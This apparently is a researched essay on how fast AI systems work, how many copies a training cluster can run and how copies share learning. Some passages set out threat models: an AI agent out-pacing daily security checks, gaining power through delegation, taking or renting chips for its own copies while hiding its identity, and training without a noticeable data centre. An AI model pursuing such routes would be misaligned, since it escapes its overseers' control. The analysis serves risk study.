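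The words "on tasks they complete successfully" matter because an agent that never finishes has no meaningful speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents in METR's earlier tests often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as the tasks got harder and the budgets larger. METR's human experts were also new to each project, so someone who already knew the work would probably have been quicker.

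Writing speed is a poor guide to how long an AI will take on a large job. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI translation of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, a single copy writing 50 tokens a second could type the whole program in 28 hours. A person typing 40 words a minute would need about 39 working weeks. Two weeks is remarkably fast, but an estimate based only on typing speed would have been about a day.

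### Fast copies or many copies

The speed of each copy also depends on how many others share its chips. To write a token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, one part at a time. They can use each part for many copies before fetching the next, so serving copies in groups takes less fetching per token. But each copy then has to wait while the chips do the calculations for the others.

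Suppose fetching the weights takes 10 milliseconds and the calculations for each copy add 0.1 milliseconds. (These numbers are invented, but real systems follow the same pattern.) A group of *n* copies then needs 10 + 0.1*n* milliseconds to write one token each.

| Copies in the group | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, all copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
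| 400 | 20 | 8,000 |

Reducing the number of copies from 100 to 10 makes each one less than twice as fast and cuts total output by more than four fifths. An operator who wants the most work from the chips will run large groups of slow copies, and one who needs an answer quickly will run a small group.

Customers can choose between faster output and more total output for the same money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the usual speed at twice the price per token. At 2.5 times the speed, a fast copy costs five times as much an hour as an ordinary one. The same money therefore buys one fast copy or five ordinary ones, and the five together write twice as much as the fast one. These prices may not match Anthropic's own costs.

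Whether faster copies or more copies are more useful depends on whether the work divides into parts. An operator can't multiply the highest speed from one setting by the largest number of copies from another, because the same chips can't provide both at once. Better chips improve both, but the operator still has to choose how to use them.

### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a task. Amdahl's law gives the resulting speedup for the whole task.

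Let *T* be the time a task takes originally, and let *s* be the share of it that goes on waiting for people or physical processes. The waiting takes *sT* and the thinking takes (1 − *s*)*T*. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and the waiting stays the same, then

- the new time is sT + (1 − s)T/k, and
- the whole task is faster by a factor of T divided by the new time, which is 1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

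If waiting takes up a fifth of the original time (*s* = 0.2) and thinking becomes 15 times faster (*k* = 15), the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/15), or about 3.9. As *k* grows, the thinking time approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/*s*, which is 5 here. Even a mind that thought a million times faster than a person would still need more than a fifth of the original time to finish the task.

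| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 15 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 1,000 | none |
| 5% | 8.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Once waiting takes up a fifth of a task's time, making an AI think 1,000 times faster instead of 15 times faster hardly matters. Most of the debate about whether machines will think hundreds or millions of times faster than people is therefore irrelevant to tasks like these, because the share of time spent waiting matters far more.

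### Computer work

Even work done entirely on a computer involves some waiting. Of the 89.5 seconds GPT-6 Astra took for an average OSWorld task, the computer spent 13.8 on operations such as opening menus and sending screenshots. If Astra did its own part 15 times faster, the whole task would take about 19 seconds, which is nearly five times faster. Even if Astra's part took no time at all, the task would be only about 6.5 times faster.

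People also lose time waiting for apps. In *OS-Omni* (2026), human testers needed about 46 steps for an average task on Android and 89 on a Mac. The Android tasks still took longer, 207 seconds against 165, partly because of the time apps took to start and respond.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried to speed up the agent's work by making the computer respond faster. They cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task then took longer, 99.0 seconds. The agent now received some screenshots before the program had finished responding, so a screenshot might lack the "Save As" window the agent had just opened. The agent then had to spend time looking again. Amdahl's law treats waiting and thinking as separate, but here the wait had been useful to the agent. A future agent could probably learn to avoid the problem by pausing for a tenth of a second.

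Waiting for people is usually a bigger problem. METR tests an agent with about 1,000 runs, done entirely on computers, which should take about a day. But the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check any run in which the agent may have cheated. If the agents are working for only one day out of ten, an agent that finished instantly would shorten the evaluation by only 10%.

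Of all fields, mathematics comes closest to having no waiting. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. This result doesn't give a sensible speed ratio, because people working 15 times faster for 88 hours would have done eight months of full-time work, and mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the problem. The models must have had some advantage other than speed, such as better ideas or more attempts.

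### Laboratory work

Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that curing cancer is different because it requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond.

Suppose a team tests cancer treatments on mice in five rounds. Each round takes two weeks of planning and analysis and eight weeks of waiting for the mice to respond, so the project takes 50 weeks. An AI that thinks 15 times faster would cut the ten weeks of planning and analysis to less than five days, but the 40 weeks of waiting would remain, so the whole project would go only 1.23 times as fast.

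Mukunda accepts that intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, but says it can't get around the wait. That underrates the value of choosing experiments well, which can reduce the total wait in a way that faster thinking alone can't. If better planning cuts the number of rounds from five to two, the project takes about 16 weeks and finishes three times sooner, even though the mice respond no faster. Teams can also reduce the wait by running several experiments at once, if none depends on another's results and there are enough laboratories.

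The same arithmetic can also check forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could not achieve this if more than a tenth of the original time was spent waiting. If thinking were 15 times faster, the limit would be about 3.6%. Biology surely involves more waiting than that, so the prediction depends on AI finding ways to make experiments faster or to need fewer of them. Amodei recognizes this in his essay, which Mukunda quotes. He asks which other inputs become the constraint once intelligence is plentiful, and points out that particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

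### Speed in a contest for power

Speed is most useful to someone seeking power when they can act several times before an opponent responds. Suppose a company's security team checks its systems once a day. A human intruder who needs two hours for each step completes four steps in an eight-hour day. An AI agent that is six times faster needs 20 minutes for each step and can work all 24 hours, so it completes 72 steps between checks. Its speed accounts for a factor of six in that difference, and its longer working day accounts for the remaining factor of three.

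But if each step also needs a reply from a person who takes four hours to answer, the agent manages only five steps a day. It would do well at breaking into computers, trading on markets or flooding a website with posts, because it can quickly see whether these have worked. It would have a much smaller advantage in winning a general's trust or negotiating a treaty.

Opponents are often organisations, which can be slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can try to stop the thief immediately, but the company may have spent months or years working out the procedures that put the employee there. Speed would help an attacker a lot against an organisation that has to work out a new response, but much less against one that has already set up defences that work without a new decision, such as locked doors and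 automatic payment limits.

An AI could also use its speed to think longer about each move, though there isn't much evidence that this helps current agents. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems from 15 papers. The two that took longest, with medians of 19.5 and 13.9 hours, were among the worst on one of the main measures, and individual agents did no better on the problems they spent longest on. Harder problems may have taken longer, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time. The researchers expect future agents to use extra time better.

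Speed helps least where power depends on building things. Mukunda cites an estimate by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project's famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost. About 80% went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Amdahl's law uses shares of time, not cost, so it can't be applied directly to these figures, but they suggest that faster physicists alone would not have produced a bomb much sooner. A group trying to seize power with new weapons would also have to build or capture factories to make them.

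An AI adviser could gain some power from its speed without fighting anyone. In the ten minutes a ruler spends reading a 750-word memo, one copy of the AI can write 30 more. A human adviser takes 19 minutes to type one, so the ruler can keep up. With the AI, the ruler can ask for fewer memos, ignore most of them, or let the AI act on smaller matters without approval. Rulers who choose the last option will act sooner than those who insist on reading everything, so competition between rulers could lead to more and more delegation.

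## Counting how many copies can run

A company that has just trained a leading model already has enough computers to run tens of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that even an AI trained only to imitate people could surpass them, in part by running many copies in parallel. A short calculation gives a rough number of copies, but the true number can be ten times lower or several times higher, mostly because of how chips use memory and how companies now train their models.

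### From training to running

A model with *N* parameters, or weights, takes about 2*N* operations to write a token, because the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the result to a total. Training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4*N* more operations per token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives the resulting 6*N* as the standard figure. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

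Suppose training lasts *T* seconds, and each copy later writes *r* tokens a second. Then

- the training cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second,
- one copy needs 2Nr operations a second, and
- the cluster can run 6ND/T ÷ 2Nr = 3D/(T × r) copies.

The size of a model doesn't change how many copies its training cluster can run. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much computing power to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes a cluster ten times larger.

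For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and copies that each write 50 tokens a second, the formula gives 45 trillion ÷ (8.64 million × 50), or about 104,000 copies. Together they would write 5.2 million tokens a second.

| Change to the example | Copies |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 104,000 |
| Training on 30 trillion tokens | 208,000 |
| Training for 200 days | 52,000 |
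| Each copy writes 125 tokens a second | 42,000 |
| Each copy writes 10 tokens a second | 521,000 |
| Each copy writes at the speed of speech (3.3 tokens a second) | 1.56 million |

Longer training lowers the number of copies that can run, because a company that spreads the same work over 200 days instead of 100 needs half as many chips. In practice, training length doesn't vary much. According to *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, 100 days is common and no leading model has trained for more than 180, since a longer run risks producing a model that is out of date on release.

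The last row describes the same total output as the first. It equals 104,000 fast copies or 1.56 million copies that write as fast as people talk, so claiming 1.56 million fast copies would be double counting.

Companies also have a commercial reason to raise *D*. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which gets the best model for a given amount of training. But a company pays for training once and for running the model every day, so a small saving on each token can repay a much more expensive training run (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026). Attempting each problem many times also favours smaller models trained on more text (*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, 2026). With a fixed number of training operations, a company that halves *N* can double *D*, and the same cluster can then run twice as many copies.

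### Memory, long texts and idle chips

The formula assumes that chips are as productive when running a model as when training it, but they are usually much less so. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that chips achieve 40% of their rated speed in training but only 10% when serving customers, which would cut the 104,000 copies to 26,000. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the figure for serving at 5% to 30%, which would give 13,000 to 78,000 copies.

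Memory is a large part of the reason. Besides the weights, the chips have to store a cache for each copy. The cache holds calculations about the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process it all again for every new token. Copies working on different texts can share the weights but not their caches, and the chips have to read a copy's cache each time it writes a token.

Dean works through an example with a model of 10 trillion parameters on a large chip he expected to exist in 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The weights take up 5 terabytes, and about 11 are left for caches after other uses. A copy with 20,000 tokens of text needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so one chip has room for 440 copies, and a thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If each copy had 200,000 tokens of text and its cache grew in proportion, the thousand chips would have room for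 only 44,000. The operator could also use the thousand chips to run just 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which is 30 times faster, but their total output would be 93% lower.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, and shows how much that output depends on the length of the text. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dividing the estimates by 50 tokens a second per copy gives the number of copies that could run at once.

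| Input for each 1,000 tokens written | Tokens a second, all chips | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 million |

An ordinary chat is close to the first row. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input, and their sessions can reach several hundred thousand. An agent trying to gain power would presumably need to track a lot of information, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant to the adviser analogy. Even that row's figure may be too high for the best models, since Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than some of them.

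Many models, including Kimi K2.6, use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* is the number used per token. It still cancels out of the formula, but the chips have to store all the parameters. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large group of copies may need nearly all 671 billion loaded, because different tokens use different parameters.

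The number of copies also depends on the type of chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X* reports a measured 1,608 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second, or about 32 copies per chip. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI300X* reports 240 tokens a second on an older chip from the same maker, or about five copies. Running 104,000 copies of R1 would take about 3,200 of the newer chips or 21,700 of the older ones. At the prices SemiAnalysis quotes, one copy costs about five cents an hour on the newer chip and 20 cents on the older one.

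DeepSeek's service offers a rough check on this reasoning. *DeepSeek Open Infra* (Srivathsun, 2025) reports that the company trained DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, with 2,048 chips. Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek served V3 and R1 with an average of 1,814 chips of the same type. The models generated 168 billion tokens at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, which is equivalent to about 93,000 copies running on average. At 50 tokens a second, the same output would require about 39,000 copies. DeepSeek therefore ran tens of thousands of copies on a cluster about the size of the one that trained V3.

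### Reinforcement learning

The 6*ND* rule covers only the stage when a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes its own attempts at problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Each token the model writes takes about ten operations per parameter. *sGPO* (2026) counts two for writing the token, two for comparing it with the output of a fixed reference model, and six for updating the weights. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also counts ten, but replaces the two for comparison with two for recalculating how likely the model was to write that token.

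If the model writes *R* tokens during reinforcement learning, and *T* now covers both stages of training, the formula becomes (3D + 5R)/(T × r). Adding five trillion written tokens to the example, still within 100 days, raises the number of copies from 104,000 to 162,000, because doing the extra work in the same time requires a larger cluster, which can run more copies.

This correction can be large. Dean estimated that training after the first stage would use 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027. If the 15 trillion tokens of text accounted for only 40% of the operations in a 100-day run, the cluster could run 260,000 copies. Even that figure may be too low, because writing attempts during later training uses chips as inefficiently as serving customers does, so the company needs more chips than one would estimate by counting operations.

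Reinforcement learning also tends to produce models that write out long reasoning, which reduces how much work each copy gets done but not how many copies can run. *Counting AGIs* notes that if an AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, it takes ten times as many copies to match one worker.

### Published estimates

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) made one of the best-known early estimates. He assumed that the first AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. He concluded that the developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age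 population.

Karnofsky's figure is so high because he assumed that training would take vastly more computation than running. In the 15-trillion-token example, the operations used for training would run one copy for only about 28,500 years. To reach his ratio at the same writing speed, a model would have to train on about 11,000 times as many tokens, most of them probably from its own practice. His figure describes a possible future system and is a poor guide to current ones.

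*Counting AGIs* describes a calculation based on OpenAI's GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies a cluster performing 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, that cluster could generate three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each, or 60,000 copies writing 50. Davidson expected each new generation to have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data, so that its training cluster could run ten times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thought in 2024 that better algorithms would keep the cost per token roughly constant even as models improved, and so estimated perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents".

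Amodei wrote in 2024 that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it", each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matched the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats the claim word for word and asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) also reported the 50 million figure, but it comes from a thought experiment, and Amodei gives no calculation for it. By the formula, running even one million copies at 50 tokens a second would require a cluster about ten times as large, relative to the size of the model, as the one in the example.

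Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's models could write about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the number of chips OpenAI used for running models across its whole fleet and on figures for ChatGPT's use. That equals the output of 4.4 million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. If people think at 380 words a minute, they process about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so the same output would match that of between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of seven million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

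| Source | What the estimate covers | Number | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold Takes | Future human-level AI, each copy running for a year | Several hundred million | 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy |
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs* | GPT-4 on its training cluster | 300,000 | 10 tokens a second per copy |
| Amodei | Future powerful AI on its training cluster | Millions | 10–100 times human speed |
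| Dean | AI researchers at one company in 2027 | 300,000–600,000 | 6% of the company's compute; 230–430 tokens a second |
| Epoch AI | Workers that OpenAI's chips could match in 2025 | 7 million | A mix of thinking speed and software tasks |

Two estimates from personal websites cover the whole world. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) divides the AI industry's yearly revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of a "digital employee" and gets 6.8 million. It assumes that each employee writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, although a copy could run for all 168. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one Nvidia H100 chip can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. The world had the equivalent of about four million H100s at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of at most eight million experts,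 compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers.

Epoch AI's figure for one company is about the same as these two for the whole world, though mostly by coincidence. Epoch AI counts what OpenAI's chips could produce, while 01.me counts what customers pay for. The least certain step in all of these estimates is deciding how many tokens equal a person's work. *Counting AGIs* estimates that GPT-4 running on its training cluster could do the work of between 51,800 and 5.9 million people, depending on whether one worker equals 13.3 or 1.2 tokens a second and whether the model is assumed to use all or a tenth of its parameters for each token.

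In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answer was that within five years of the first such system, their combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion people. That is an estimate of how much the systems might matter morally, so it shouldn't be added to the estimates of workers.

### How fast the number could grow

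Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, partly because investment is rising. If investment stopped growing, they estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Actual prices for a given level of performance have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the study, partly because sellers compete.

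If the same budget paid for four times as many copies of a model each year, a budget that pays for 104,000 copies today would pay for 6.7 million in three years. If effective compute instead grew tenfold a year and all of it went into running that model, there would be 104 million copies in three years.

However, those would all be copies of a three-year-old model. To get a better one, a company has to use some of its extra computing power for training. If it does ten times as many training operations in the same 100 days and divides the increase equally between parameters and training tokens, the numbers of parameters, tokens and copies each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

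Genewein and colleagues give similar reasons for doubt. More advanced AI might need much more computing power, and a large share of useful work might require the largest models. This is especially likely in contests such as cyber-defence, where both sides would use more AI as it got cheaper. Companies might also use most new computing power for research or for simulations that produce training data, leaving less for running copies.

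Epoch AI forecasts that growth in hardware alone will multiply the world's capacity to run a fixed model by 3.4 each year. This is close to the 3.75 obtained by multiplying Genewein and colleagues' factors for hardware and investment. But Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continue, chips will become scarcer relative to demand, and anyone who wants to run a million extra copies will have to outbid other users.

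Output may also grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for them to share. If doubling the training also doubles what each copy produces, total output rises fourfold. Epoch AI thinks this works only within limits, because more training eventually stops making up for less computing power when running the model. The calculation also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, which is often untrue when they work on the same problem.

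### Training one expert

Raising and educating a surgeon or a physicist takes about 25 to 30 years, and the second takes as long as the first. A country that wanted 104,000 more of them would need at least 2.6 million person-years of growing up and studying, as well as the parents and teachers. Even if it taught them all at the same time, it would still have to wait 25 years.

A person reading 238 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 270,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens of training text. But training happens only once, however many copies of the model run. Divided among 104,000 copies, the text comes to 144 million tokens each, which the same person could read in about two years and seven months. After training, an operator with spare chips can start another copy in minutes.

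The ability to run many copies is the largest difference between an AI and the adviser in LeCun's comparison. A company that trains a model as brilliant as the best human adviser also gets a large workforce, whether or not it planned to.

### What a copy count does not measure

The formula does not measure the quality of the copies. Because *N* cancels out, it gives the same count for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 800 billion, if both train on the same amount of text for the same time.

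A large number of copies also doesn't mean there is useful work for all of them. Epoch AI warns that its seven million digital workers could not do the jobs of seven million people, because current models can't do some tasks however much computing power they use. Its comparison with the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million staff, is therefore a better guide to how much text the chips can produce than to what OpenAI could run with them.

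A company also has other uses for its chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies use about 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Running 104,000 copies for some new purpose would take an entire training cluster, and a tenth of the cluster would run 10,400. An AI that wanted copies for its own purposes would have to get the company's permission or take the chips without it. Karnofsky treats the training cluster as only a starting point, because AIs that do valuable work could earn money and rent more chips. They would still need someone willing to rent to them, or a way to hide their identity.

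## Checking what one copy can pass on to the others

Every copy of a model has the skills that training put into the weights, but a new copy starts without the information other copies have gathered while running. How quickly and completely copies can share that information depends on the method they use, though people who warn about AI often describe the sharing as instant and complete.

| Way of sharing | What the other copies get | When they get it | Main limit |
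| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying finished weights | Every skill from training | As soon as the file arrives | Leaves out anything learned since training |
| Averaging weight changes | What each copy learned from its own data | During training, after each exchange | Needs the same design and similar weights |
| Passing notes and files | Whatever a copy wrote down | As soon as they read it | Leaves out whatever the copy didn't write down |

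### Copying the weights

A model's weights are numbers, so computers can copy them exactly. At two bytes per weight, a model with 12 billion weights fills a 24-gigabyte file, which takes 38 seconds to send over a five-gigabit-per-second connection. A model with a trillion weights takes just under an hour.

An operator can also duplicate a session that is already under way. If a copy has spent three hours reading a company's contracts, the operator can start 100 more from that point, and all of them will have read the contracts. Combining sessions is much harder than duplicating one. If each of the 100 copies then reads a different lawsuit, one copy can find out what another learned only by reading the same lawsuit or reading what the other copy wrote.

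### Averaging what copies learn in training

Copies can combine what they learn while training is still going on. In the simplest version, each round has five steps:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads its own batch of text and predicts every next token.
3. The computer compares the predictions with the real text and works out a small change to each weight that would have made them more accurate.
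4. The copies send each other these changes and average them.
5. Every copy adds the average to its weights, which makes all the copies identical again.

Let θ stand for the weights, *M* for the number of copies, and d₁, d₂ and so on for the changes that the copies compute. Then

- the average change is d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M)/M, and
- every copy's new weights are θ + d.

Here is one round for three copies of a model with only two weights:

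| | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Change from copy A's data | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Change from copy B's data | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Change from copy C's data | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Average change | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| New value in every copy | 0.53 | −0.22 |

If the batches are the same size, the average is exactly the change that a single copy would have computed from all three batches together. A thousand copies training this way are therefore equivalent to one copy that trains on a thousand batches at a time.

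Averaging also dilutes anything that only one copy came across. Copy A computed a change of 0.06 to the first weight from its data, but this added only 0.02 to the average. With a thousand copies, it would have added 0.00006. The copies learn well from patterns that appear in many batches, but may learn very little from something that one of them saw once.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton has made this kind of sharing central to his warnings about AI. In May 2023 he announced he was leaving Google, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital and human intelligence compare, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, and had believed that making them more like the brain would make them smarter, according to a remark in CEOInterviews'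 *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. Then he realised that digital copies could pool what they learned in a way that brains can't.

Hinton was impressed by how much models knew for their size. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his estimates that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Another possible explanation is that many copies can read different parts of the internet at the same time and share what they learn.

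In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton compares digital computers with analog ones that work more like brains. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precisely made parts, but in return they can all run the same model. A brain-like analog computer could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge would then work only on that hardware and would be lost with it, unless a younger machine learned to mimic the older one's outputs. Hinton compares this mimicry to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

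Hinton estimated the difference in a February 2026 interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If a model has a trillion weights, its copies share on the order of a trillion bits in each exchange. People share perhaps 100 bits in a sentence, or ten bits a second if they are lucky. Hinton concluded that the copies are billions of times better at sharing. At ten bits a second, a person would have to talk for about 3,200 years to convey a trillion bits.

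Hinton also told Mitchell that most technology executives imagine themselves as a chief executive with a much smarter secretary, whom they can always fire. This is very like the adviser analogy. Hinton doesn't think the arrangement will work, partly because a smarter AI could persuade people to do things for it.

However, Hinton's view is closer to LeCun's than this suggests. He thinks people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control, so for him the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants control. LeCun is confident that engineers can do this. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton said that nobody knows what will happen and that he wished he had worried about it sooner.

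### Whether the copies really share a trillion bits

Hinton's figure measures how much data the copies send, which is far more than they learn. The copies start each round with identical weights, so the change that one of them computes can't contain more new information than the text it has just read. If that text was a million tokens long, it held at most about 17 million bits, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes 17 bits. At Hinton's ten bits a second, a person could pass that on in about 20 days of non-stop talking, rather than 3,200 years. The copies still have a huge advantage, because they can make the exchange in seconds and with thousands of others at once.

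Hinton's argument may be strongest for agents that work in the real world. He pointed out to Mitchell that a computer can process stored images quickly, but an agent dealing with people has to wait for their replies, which limits how fast it can gain experience. Copies can partly get around this limit by sharing what they learn. If 10,000 copies each spent a working day negotiating with customers and then pooled what they had learned, each would have the benefit of about 40 working years of negotiation, although none would have seen how any of the deals turned out a year later.

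### Training across distant data centres

In standard training, all the chips share their updates to the model after every step and wait for the slowest. This requires very fast connections, so companies have trained their leading models on tightly connected clusters. Google researchers developed DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups then average how far their weights have moved since the last exchange. If they exchange every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as in standard training.

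*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that also removes most of the waiting. A central program combines the weights of whichever groups have sent theirs, as long as enough have. It gives more influence to groups that have done more work. For example, a group that processed twice as much text in the same number of steps counts four times as much. A group that breaks down gets the latest weights when it returns.

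The Google team simulated runs in which each chip failed about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. These are the shares of the chips' time that went on useful training:

| How the run was organised | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group that stops at every failure | 72% | 18% |
| One group that carries on without the failed chips | 88% | 40% |
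| 4 separate groups | 96% | 73% |
| 16 separate groups | 99% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The training used connections of two to five gigabits a second, about what already exists between data centres, and finished more than 20 times faster than standard methods would have. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. In separate tests on real models, its average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. The copies could apparently learn almost as much with less than 1% of the usual traffic, which is another reason not to measure learning by the number of bits sent.

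Other groups have had similar results. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) cut communication in a different way and got about the same error as full sharing in substantially less time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps disagreement among the copies low without requiring them to agree exactly after each exchange, and its results range from comparable with DiLoCo's to nearly identical.

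An AI that learns from many copies therefore doesn't have to be in one building. Douillard mentions using spare chips wherever they are, which would help a company short of computing power. It could also help someone train a large model without a large, easily noticed data centre, although 12 billion parameters is small compared with leading models.

### What a copy learns on the job

At a conference in May 2023, Hinton said of copies of a model, "Whenever one learns anything, all the others know it". That is roughly true in training, apart from the dilution, but it isn't true of the copies people use every day, because their weights don't change. Genewein and colleagues say that today's training usually produces a model with frozen parameters, and they list learning beyond a single session among the large open problems.

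Suppose one of 104,000 copies discovers that a certain supplier always lowers its price after the third refusal. Unless someone passes the lesson on, the other copies won't know it, and the first copy will lose it when its session ends, whereas a human buyer would remember it.

One obstacle to updating the weights every night is that a model can forget older skills, because changes that fit new data also alter weights those skills depend on. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem at Bosch, which introduced new product configurations while the old ones stayed in production. There were 25 configurations over five years, and keeping all the old sensor data for retraining was often impractical. Methods designed to learn without forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as simply retraining on the new data.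 But these models only predict when machines need maintenance, a much narrower job than a language model's.

Some researchers think a general solution is close. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses. In December 2026, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* described an open language model that analyses its own mistakes and changes its own parameters without a new round of training.

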